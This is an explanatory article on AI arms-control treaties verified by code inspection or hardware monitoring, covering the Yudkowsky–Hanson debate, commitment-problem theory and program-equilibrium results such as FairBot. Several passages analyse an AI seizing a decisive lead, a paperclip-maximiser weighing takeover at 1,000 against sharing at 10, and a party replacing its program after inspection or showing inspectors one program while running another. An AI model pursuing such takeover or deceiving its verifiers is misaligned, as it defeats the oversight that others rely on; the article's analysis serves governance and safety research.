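# Treaties verified by source-code inspection or continuous monitoring as a safeguard against winner-take-all technology

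## The proposal and the debate it came from

Some technologies may let whoever masters them first dominate everyone else. One proposed safeguard is a treaty that the possible winners agree to before any of them has won. Each party accepts limits on what it will build, or on what it will do with a lead, and lets the others check that it complies. The others could inspect the source code that determines how the party's system behaves, or they could continuously monitor its laboratories, machines and staff instead of visiting occasionally.

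The proposal originates in a brief passage of "Singletons Rule OK", a blog post published on 30 November 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post was part of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and its main subject was whether a world under a single authority would really be so bad. Yudkowsky mentioned that he had not yet discussed "patches" that might avert a sudden leap to dominance, and gave the example of "binding agreements enforced by source code examination or continuous monitoring", made ahead of the event. He did not specify the parties, the inspectors or the penalties. He added in parentheses that so much work might be unnecessary if rational agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma,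 a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated.

An agreement is binding here if a party cannot profitably break it later, either because someone would stop the party or because the party's own construction rules out the breach. The second possibility is easier to imagine for a computer program than for a state, and Yudkowsky left open which kind of party he meant. A few lines later, his example of an unbound party is a superintelligent AI that has "not previously executed any somehow-binding treaty". So the signatories may have been AIs, the people racing to build them, or both. This matters because a program, unlike a government, can hand over its own source code.

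### The exchange with Robin Hanson

The elements of the proposal had come up two weeks before. On 16 November Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a round of innovation gets ahead of the rest. Shared standards and information leaks narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. He thought leaks explained why the gains from farming and industry spread far more evenly than those from the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth.

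Yudkowsky replied with additions, two of which are early forms of the treaty idea. Under "trust-busting", the competitors together, or some outside force, limit how much power any one of them may have. He noted that this depends on how well monitoring works and on how fast and effective enforcement is. Under "compacts", competitors who can make and keep binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky ventures end up less unequal. He listed both as things that other people tended to focus on, while he focused on how quickly a competitor's output turns into a resource for its next round of work.

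That interest led Yudkowsky, on 27 November, to the example that set off the quarrel. He imagined a world of "uploads", human minds copied into computers, doing research at ten thousand times human speed. Suppose one state finds an improvement that makes its uploads think 50% faster, and finds it fifty minutes before anyone else. Those fifty minutes equal about a year of research, enough to find the next improvement and the one after. When progress is this steep, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. Today, a laboratory result of the same size, such as a battery that is 50% better, changes nothing until someone builds a factory.

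Yudkowsky pointed out that if the leader published its methods and let everyone join in, each participant would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a trick for running uploads ten times faster. He raised this verification problem three days before he wrote the sentence about treaties.

Hanson answered on 29 November with a post called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can frame any technology as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war in which each side concludes that it must never cooperate with the other. In his view, a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes that it exists, so careless talk about decisive technologies may start the race it describes. He added that most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners seldom hurt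 others much. He also thought that governments that had treated a technology as a race had wasted a great deal of money and overrated the advantage of moving first.

He accepted that a decisive lead was possible. If one group alone made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, he wrote, it could gain enormous wealth and might turn that into overwhelming military power. But he put the burden of proof on those who say this transition is different, since all big transitions let someone win big.

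### Three landscapes

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the danger comes from the technology, not from how people talk about it. To argue this, he distinguished three "landscapes" that competitors might face.

| Landscape | If nobody shares technology | If everybody shares technology | Where he placed what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates | |
| Steep | One participant pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates | Nanotechnology, probably |
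| Cliffs | One participant can dominate | One participant can still dominate | AI |

In the steep landscape, advantages compound. Sharing solves this because the front runner then controls only a small fraction of total progress. In the landscape with cliffs, sharing is not enough. Even after the participants have traded everything they know, one of them may make a single further discovery that would let it take over the world. Yudkowsky wrote that a participant could also take over by withdrawing from the arrangement and either keeping its own advances private while following what the others publish, or simply doing its own research. He also placed in this landscape any technology whose progress is hard to share.

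His sentence about binding agreements concerned the cliffs, which are the harder case. On a landscape that is only steep, a treaty must ensure that everybody actually shares. Where there are cliffs, it must also keep every party away from the edge or settle beforehand what a party may do after going over, and it must stop any party from leaving when leaving would benefit it.

Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible, but only on the steep landscape. Neither man drew out the consequence for treaties. If Hanson was right that fear causes much of the danger, then a credible way to reassure rivals might remove most of it, and a treaty could succeed fairly easily. If Yudkowsky was right about AI, a treaty is more necessary, but a simple one is much less likely to work. Hanson's warning also applies to the negotiations themselves. A government that tries to persuade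 a rival to open its laboratories by arguing that whoever comes first will rule the world also gives that rival a reason to race.

### An option and not an act

The two men also disagreed about what "winner-take-all" means. In "Singletons Rule OK" Yudkowsky defined such a technology as one that, other things being equal, tends to give some local entity the option of becoming the sole decision-maker at the top of the world order. His definition doesn't require the entity to take that option. He expected an AI with no regard for human values to take it, because it would be choosing between a payoff of 10 and one of 1,000, but he thought that other possible agents with the same power would leave people alone.

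The distinction did not persuade Hanson. If everything is at stake, he had written, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you to death. He asked for one term for the shape of the landscape and another for the outcome, so that people could argue that the first leads to the second. For a treaty, though, Yudkowsky's definition is the useful one because it separates two things that an agreement might control. The parties could agree that nobody acquires the option, or they could let someone acquire it and bind the holder in advance to share the proceeds, as in the "compacts" of the earlier list.

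The debate did not settle how steep AI progress would be. In a post the same day, 30 November, Hanson said he found it hardest to believe that an AI might double its abilities in something like an hour, far faster than rival teams could react. He accepted that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions written about fifteen years later, rates Hanson's as probably somewhat better, notably on how easily AI developers share advances.

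### What a singleton is

The word "singleton" in Yudkowsky's title comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could also be a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows, provided that people can monitor compliance well enough. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

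Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He suggested that a singleton people set up beforehand might distribute benefits more fairly than one that a single state or small group creates by winning. But a bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

His definition is broad enough to cover some treaties. An agreement that could reliably stop every party on Earth from building a certain technology would have at least some of the features of a singleton, so people who fear a single winner may also fear a treaty meant to prevent one. One commenter under *Singletons Rule OK* preferred contending powers, with "lots of incidental casualties", to any singleton he could think of.

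Another exchange in those comments anticipated the later argument about verification. Yudkowsky had worried about a murderer who holds captive minds in a private star system. A commenter named Russell proposed that a hundred neighbours coerce the man by pointing enormous lasers at him. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing, since suffering does not show on the surface. The reply was "trust but verify", on the grounds that a healthy society can account for roughly what its resources go into and that a project of that size needs subcontractors who leave traces. The case is far-fetched, but the approach is practical, because an inspector who cannot see what a computation is doing may still be able to count the machines that run it.

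### Code, weights and compute

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured an advanced AI as a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code, so an inspector who read the code would see the AI's whole mind. AI developers now write a fairly short program that trains a model on large amounts of data. Training adjusts a vast collection of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model behaves together with the code that runs them. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them, the way a programmer often can with a page of code. Inspecting the "source code" of a trained AI therefore has to include its weights, training code and data, and the inspector would still have trouble interpreting them.

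"Compute" means both the hardware that trains and runs these systems and the amount of calculation they use. The unit for that amount is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules. It does not give certainty, and how much confidence is enough depends on how much harm a single undetected breach would do. The inspector is the party that checks, and the inspected party is the one that allows itself to be checked. In a mutual agreement, each party is both.

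Recent detailed proposals tend to rely on monitoring, especially of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training with FLOP thresholds and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft justifies this approach on the grounds that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas the chips pass through a few bottlenecks, and one company, NVIDIA, designs most of them.

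A second scheme appeared in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project calls it "Plan A" and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* describes how each country would move its chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. In both schemes, the parties mainly try to keep anyone from acquiring the option too early, rather than share out a winner's proceeds.

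### What the proposal needs

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, soon treated the matter as an arms control problem. His *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how the case of intelligent software differs from the history of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. Their reasons and Yudkowsky's remark about monitoring and enforcement together yield four requirements.

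The parties need a reason to sign early. While no party leads, each has reason to fear both a rival's victory and an accident in a rival's laboratory. Shulman and Armstrong considered these stronger grounds for agreement than any that nuclear weapons provide. A party that already expects to win has less to gain from signing. Restraint also means giving up, from the first day, some of the large economic and humanitarian benefits that ordinary advances in AI bring.

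Such treaties require evidence of compliance. A nuclear programme requires rare materials and large specialised equipment that outsiders can identify. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research required only skilled people and computing hardware, so verification would mean extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout each country's territory. They thought early AI systems might eventually make this easier.

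Evidence of a violation has to arrive before it is too late to stop the violator. The time from the start of the violation to that point is the breakout time. If the breakout time is five years, an inspection every six months may be enough. In Yudkowsky's example of the fast uploads, however, a lead of fifty minutes might be decisive.

A treaty also needs an effective response to violations. States can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact because the violator is still vulnerable to them. Shulman and Armstrong observed that a party that had secretly carried out an intelligence explosion, with AI systems rapidly designing better successors, might be able to withstand any sanctions that followed. The other parties would have to act while the violator was still weak enough for their action to matter, and be willing to do so on the evidence they had by then.

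## Why a promise made in advance does not hold by itself

Suppose two governments agree today that neither will use a breakthrough to dominate the other. Both mean it, and both prefer the agreement to a race. Two years later one of them makes the breakthrough. It now gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, and the other can do little to stop it. If both sides could foresee this when they signed, the agreement was worth little even then. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone prefers at the start fails because everyone knows that someone will later have reason to break it.

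### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

The theory comes from the study of war, which is puzzling because it is destructive. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each has an even chance of winning the whole territory, so it can expect 50 minus 10, or 40, from a war. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Fearon asked what could keep rational leaders from reaching one, and found essentially two answers. Leaders may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that neither side knows what the other would accept. Or they may know which deal would suit them both but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

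For his second answer, Fearon assumed that the states have no secrets and that their motives never change. They still can't trust each other if the situation itself rewards breaking an agreement. His example is two gunslingers in a place without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Both could live in peace, but neither can credibly promise not to shoot first.

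Repeated dealings can't enforce the promise when one side can eliminate the other, because an eliminated rival can't retaliate. In other settings, the threat of retaliation sustains a lot of cooperation. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal research, add that patience makes things worse. Patient players normally cooperate more readily because they care about future goodwill. But when a single victory removes the rival for good, patient players care more about the permanent gain, and the one-time losses from fighting seem small in comparison.

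### When power is about to shift

The gunslingers' situation is the same every day, but a technology race is closer to another of Fearon's cases, in which one side is about to grow stronger. Some invented numbers illustrate this case, using the version of the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently settle who gets the income but destroy a fifth of it. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance next year. If they fight now, it can expect 24 a year and its rival 56. Both would do better with a permanent division that gives the rising state 34 and its rival 66. But next year the rising state could expect 64 a year from a war, so it will no longer accept 34, and its rival will keep 36 at most. The rival foresees this and attacks now, because it expects 56 from a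 war today.

The rising state could try to pay in advance. It can offer at most the whole 100 this year, which is 44 more than its rival expects from war. From next year the rival loses 20 a year by having stayed at peace, so by the third year its total losses exceed the extra 44. A large, rapid shift is therefore the hard case. If the same shift took thirty years, the rising state could make concessions from thirty years of income, and its rival would worry less about losses so far away.

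Under Powell's condition for war, bargaining between very patient states breaks down if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that war destroys. Here 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4, which is more than 0.2. If war destroyed half of the prize, no shift would be large enough. Bargaining is therefore less likely to break down when war would be very destructive, but a technology that let the leader disarm its rivals with little destruction would remove this restraint. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a state many technological generations ahead might be able to do so safely, even against rivals with nuclear weapons.

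Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack. His historical case is 1914, when German leaders expected Russia to keep growing stronger and dreaded what it would then do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon judged such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would be drawn into a bolder policy whatever it had originally wanted. He thought this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but did not produce the war by itself. He was also sceptical that leaders often reason like the gunslingers, since the powers of 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons.

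Sometimes the parties are dividing something that is itself a source of power. If each concession makes the recipient only slightly stronger, the two sides can avoid war through a long series of small adjustments. Powell showed that this works only if no concession causes a big jump in power. If the next concession includes the mountain pass that controls the frontier, its owner may prefer to fight. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the pass would have to raise the other side's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points before its owner would prefer war, and Powell thought jumps of that size less plausible in geography. A discovery at the edge of a cliff in one of Yudkowsky's landscapes would be such a jump by definition.

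Two works apply this reasoning to AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects sudden gains in capability to undermine bargains between humans and AI systems. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states as one of them approaches superintelligence. Both are extrapolations, since no state or AI system has yet been in that position.

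### Ten against a thousand

In a comment on Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* (2008), Yudkowsky first gave his payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. The units are arbitrary, but taking over is worth a hundred times as much as sharing and trading.

In his scenario nobody can stop the AI any more. A treaty has to influence an earlier decision, which is whether to start cheating while the others could still intervene. Let *d* be the chance that they stop the cheat in time, and *L* the loss that a cheat suffers if they do. Yudkowsky gave no figures for either. A party that cares only about the average result has no reason to cheat if

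(1 − *d*) × 1,000 − *d* × *L* ≤ 10.

If a failed attempt brings no loss, so that *L* is 0, the others must have a 99% chance of stopping it. If *L* is 100, they need a 90% chance. For other payoffs, the required chance *d* is the value of domination minus the value of sharing, divided by the sum of the value of domination and *L*.

| Value of domination | Value of sharing | Loss if stopped (*L*) | Chance of stopping the cheat (*d*) needed to deter |
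|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | about 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | about 8% |

Penalties achieve little when the prize is so large. A loss of 100 does little to deter a party that might win 1,000. For that party, an even chance of stopping the cheat is enough only if the penalty is about as large as the prize. For a party that values domination at only 20, a loss of 100 lowers the required chance from 50% to about 8%. How high this chance, *d*, can be in practice depends largely on how much time the others have to react.

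### Who has which payoffs

The first row fits an AI that wants as much as possible of something, such as the paperclip maximiser Yudkowsky mentioned. It never has enough, so 1,000 may even be too low. It is also hard to punish, because if it cares only about the number of paperclips and its opponents switch it off, it ends up with roughly none, a payoff of about 0 rather than −100.

Hanson objected that the numbers were based on the conclusion they were supposed to support. If "unfriendly AI" means an AI that sees itself in a total war, he said, it will naturally fight rather than trade, but Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". This is a fair criticism of 1,000 as a prediction about AI in general, but it matters less for treaty design, because inspectors who cannot rule out such an AI have to plan for it.

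Governments and firms probably belong nearer the bottom of the table. A commenter under *Singletons Rule OK* wrote that normal emotions, families, social connections and reputations almost always temper business people's appetite for world domination, and that changeable public opinion does the same for states. He gave no evidence, and some rulers have not fit this description. Still, most leaders already have a lot to lose if an attempt at domination fails.

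Hanson proposed to lower the stakes further by letting rival AI projects buy shares in each other. He compared this to the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who lend to warring nations, and a player whose nation is threatened can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting it. Cross-ownership would make sharing more valuable and a rival's victory less frightening. But a share is also a promise, and a winner beyond the reach of any court could refuse to pay dividends.

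Fear may be a stronger motive than greed for governments to cheat. The formula values compliance at 10, which assumes that complying is safe. Suppose the moderate government, which values domination at 20, sees a 10% chance that its rival will cheat and win, an outcome it values at −1,000. Complying is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91. If successful cheating would remove the danger, deterring this government requires a 92.5% chance of stopping it, up from 8%. Even if it saw only a 2% chance of its rival cheating and winning, the required figure would be about 25%. A peaceful but frightened government may therefore need almost as much monitoring as a machine with unlimited goals.

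Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar spiral, the "Hobbesian trap", which a few real aggressors can start when striking first brings an advantage. Some peaceful players attack because they might be facing an aggressor, and others attack because they might be facing one of these cautious players. In the worst case everyone attacks, although everyone would have preferred peace. Hanson was right that believing in a total war can help bring one about, but this happens where the technology really does reward the first to strike. Verification raises the chance of stopping a cheat and gives honest parties less reason to cheat.

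### What the formula leaves out

Parties act on what they believe *d* to be. Suppose the true chance of stopping a cheat is 95%, which is enough to deter the ambitious party when *L* is 100. If that party thinks the chance is 80%, it expects an average gain of 120 from cheating, so it goes ahead and probably fails. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff rated his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon explains that Japan could not simply correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese claims and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. Goldstein expects worse misjudgements about AI because its capabilities are hard to measure.

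Secrecy also makes it harder for disarmament to last. Baliga and Sjöström summarise a 2008 result by Meirowitz and Sartori about rivals who cannot observe each other's weapons. If each expects the other to be unarmed, either may gain by arming secretly and attacking.

The formula also treats each party as a single decision-maker. Powell sketched a state with two factions, in which victory makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in power. That faction may then choose war even if the country as a whole would do better with a settlement, because it prefers a larger share of a smaller total. The leaders of a government or company might break a technology treaty for the same reason, keeping the gains for themselves while citizens or shareholders bear most of *L*.

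A project that races to dominate may lose control of what it builds and win nothing. This risk ought to discourage cheating, but an accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of coming first would go mainly to the winner. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the risk would also discourage some parties more than others, and they expected the states with the most optimistic or cavalier view of it to be more likely to take the lead.

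### Why later punishment is too late

Heavy penalties can normally make up for patchy policing, because an offender who gets away at first, such as a burglar, can still be punished later. Suppose the other parties to a treaty could impose the loss of 100 even after a successful breach. The moderate government would then gain 20 but lose 100, so it would have no reason to cheat even if *d* were zero.

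If a successful violator could withstand later sanctions, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, the sanctions would punish only violators who failed. A party sure of success would therefore ignore the threat of sanctions, however severe.

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States therefore had a monopoly for about four years, and could have kept it only by using vast resources and sacrificing many lives. Shulman and Armstrong argued that if AI greatly accelerated research, gaps like these would let the leader make its monopoly secure with far fewer resources and deaths.

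### Three ways to make a promise binding

A promise can bind a party if an outsider punishes breaches, if the party cannot break it, or if the decision-maker is built not to cheat.

Outside punishment raises *L*, but no authority above states can impose it. The other parties have to do the punishing, and their threat is also a promise made in advance. In Fearon's model, the declining state would have no need to attack early if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept its rival's growing demands. It cannot make that commitment, because when the time comes it will prefer giving in to fighting. There is the same doubt about whether a coalition that threatens to destroy a violator's data centres would do it.

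Removing the means to cheat prevents the shift in power. Fearon noted that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength, because doing so can avert an attack. He saw an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities has a similar purpose. The danger comes at the beginning, while the parties are giving up their means to cheat. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when rebels disarm under a peace settlement, they shift power to the government, which may exploit it. Parties to a technology treaty would have to disarm at the same pace and check that the others were doing so.

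A decision-maker built to keep its word would do so even when a breach would pay. Human institutions manage this only in part. A constitution can protect a minority from a majority that later regrets its promises, but people can overturn it. Software might do better. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, people could build institutions that would very probably pursue almost any chosen goals faithfully until an outside force stopped them or the goals themselves required stopping. Keeping a treaty could be one of those goals. A party with that goal would prefer complying to cheating whatever the odds, so nobody would need to threaten it.

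This solution would come late, because it relies on much of the technology that the treaty is supposed to control. It also reassures a rival only if the rival can tell a party built to keep its word from one that merely claims to be. A rival can at least inspect a program's code, but governments have no good way to prove that they are built to keep their word.

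## Agreements between programs that can read each other

Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied whether programs that can read each other's source code could keep agreements without an outside enforcer.

They usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, with no court and no later meeting. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
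| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2.

### Cooperating only with a copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a computer program that chooses for the player, and each program can read the other before choosing. Tennenholtz relied on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. His one-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

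If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects. The switcher then gets 0 by defecting and cannot do better. This is a program equilibrium, in which no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The submitted programs carry out the punishment automatically, whereas a coalition that threatens to punish a violator may back down when the time comes.

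Tennenholtz also proved a general result for any game with any number of players. Any achievable outcome is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff that the others can hold that player to, however well the player responds. Economists call results of this type folk theorems. They normally apply to repeated games, where players cooperate for fear of losing future cooperation, but Tennenholtz's result gives the same range of outcomes in a game played only once.

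That range includes bad outcomes. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing only its own program. Mutual inspection makes cooperation possible, but the parties still have to choose programs that cooperate.

The exact-copy program is also fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that if someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy, the original will defect against it. Two rival laboratories are very unlikely to write identical programs. Each could give its program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but then people would have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and the inspection would contribute little.

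### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Two programs can't both do this by running each other, because each run would start another and neither program would finish.

The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

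Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can prove facts about programs and about its own proofs. Löb's theorem says that if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

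1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true. Both facts follow from the programs' text, so the system can prove them.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true. The system can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
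5. Since the proof exists, both FairBots find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The fourth step follows from a short argument. Suppose the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". Let L be a sentence that means "if L has a proof, then P is true". If L had a proof, the system could also prove that L has a proof, and from these two facts it could prove P. By the assumption, P would then be true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is what L means, so the argument is a proof of L. L therefore has a proof, and P follows.

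The argument would still work if the two FairBots were written in different programming languages, because it uses only what the programs do. But it depends on what they do by default. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of FairBot with the opposite default, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Löb's theorem then implies that two such programs defect against each other. A treaty clause that presumes good faith until someone proves otherwise can therefore lead to mutual defection.

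FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste, since FairBot could have earned 3 points by defecting instead of 2, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. An unconditional promise to share therefore gives a party no protection among programs like PrudentBot.

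### Searches that have to end

FairBot as defined above might search forever, so a practical version has to stop after checking every proof up to some length. Critch showed that this does not bring back the original difficulty, provided that the limit is large enough. The program can still prove what the result of its opponent's search will be, even though that search is as long as its own. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives a proof that fits within the limit, because the proof does not have to go through the opponent's search step by step.

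Duclaux and colleagues turned this bounded theory into about 159,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Language models wrote most of the lines, but the checker accepts only valid proofs. The work also exposed a gap that arises when a program cooperates only because its own search fails, since a proof that the search fails may be longer than the search itself. In one example, a program defects against a single named opponent and cooperates with everyone else, including the bounded FairBot. Whether the bounded FairBot can prove this within its limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it can't, it defects even though the other program cooperates.

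*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed an alternative program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, epsilon, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating. The others copy that move in turn, so both players cooperate. If epsilon is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

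This version has a small weakness, since a constant defector can exploit it 5% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the defector earns 0.15 on average and would have earned 2 by cooperating. But with Yudkowsky's payoffs of 1,000 for domination and 10 for sharing, a 5% chance of domination is worth 50. Epsilon would have to be below 1% for sharing to be the better choice, and the chain would then contain more than 100 programs on average.

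The method also works badly with more than two parties. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer explain why in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). With three players, each simulation has to simulate two others, so with an epsilon of 5% it starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of simulations grows without end. They found simulation-based programs that support many more equilibria, but proved that such programs cannot reach every outcome Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless they can all see the same random numbers. A treaty among several AI developers would need either shared random numbers or some form of proof.

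### A lottery for the discovery

Both programs make a choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but perhaps only the winner does in a race for a decisive technology. Suppose two AI programs are equally likely to make the discovery. The winner can keep the proceeds or share them equally, and the loser can't influence that choice. This example uses the payoffs from *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), which studies almost the same situation. The prize is 60, and an amount *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*) to whoever receives it, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

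| | Either party, before the draw | Winner, after the draw | Loser, after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs share | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Both programs take | 2.06 | 4.11 | 0 |

Each program is written to share if it wins, provided it can prove that the other program would have shared if the other had won. The loser never gets the chance to share, so its code is the only evidence of what it would have done.

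The argument about the two FairBots applies without change. A proof that either program will share if it wins makes it true that the other will too, so by Löb's theorem both statements have proofs, and whichever program wins will share. If one party instead submits a program that always takes, the other program reads it, finds no proof that it will share, and takes as well if it wins. The cheating party's expected payoff falls from 3.43 to 2.06.

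Agreeing in advance to share the prize is better than racing for it only because half the prize is worth much more than half the value of the whole. For a party that values every unit equally, a guaranteed 30 is worth the same as an even chance of 60, so it has no reason to sign unless the race would waste part of the prize. An AI with Yudkowsky's payoffs values an even chance of 1,000 at 500, so it would refuse a treaty that offered only trade and shared technology, worth 10, and would want about half of everything instead.

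Unequal odds are easier to deal with. With Glass's payoffs, a party with a 90% chance of winning has an expected utility of 3.70 without a treaty, compared with 3.43 from an equal split. But if it gets 45 and its rival gets 15, both do better than they would without a treaty. Tennenholtz's theorem allows such terms, and the two programs could include them.

### The inspected program has to remain in charge

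After the draw, the winner would gain another 0.68 by taking instead of sharing, and the loser can't retaliate. Only the winner's program prevents this. In Tennenholtz's model, players cannot change their programs once the others have read them. In a real race, months or years might pass between the inspection and the discovery, and the winner's owner might then replace the program with one that takes everything. The loser's proof would still be correct for the old program, but it wouldn't apply to the new one.

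Both parties can foresee this when they sign. Neither can then learn anything useful from the other's code, so the commitment problem returns. Both expect the winner to take, and their prospects fall back to 2.06.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version. If each player can always make its program act differently without changing anything the other side sees, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game without inspection, setting aside random choices of program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. A player can make such a change by replacing its program after the inspection or by showing the inspector one program while running another.

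Tennenholtz noted that the computer running the programs does not necessarily have the authority to carry out the actions they select. This matters when governments or companies hold the discovery. If a state's program outputs "share" but officials control the technology, the output is only advice. Inspection can replace an enforcer only if the inspected program itself controls the discovery and nobody can overrule it.

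An AI that controls its own discovery has no owner to overrule it, but it may rewrite itself, and a decisive discovery might well be a better way to do so. The loser therefore needs a proof that covers every successor the winner might build. Sharing is a single act in the game, but it probably wouldn't be in practice. The winner might have to keep sharing for decades, while its successors become far more capable than the program the loser read.

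### What the parties have to reveal

The proofs also assume that each party discloses everything that affects the decision. A program may load data or instructions from elsewhere, and a clause about sharing is unreliable if another part of the system can cancel it. Instead of its whole AI, a party could submit a small negotiating program that would be easy to analyse and reveal few secrets. But the other side would then need separate evidence that the AI will obey the program.

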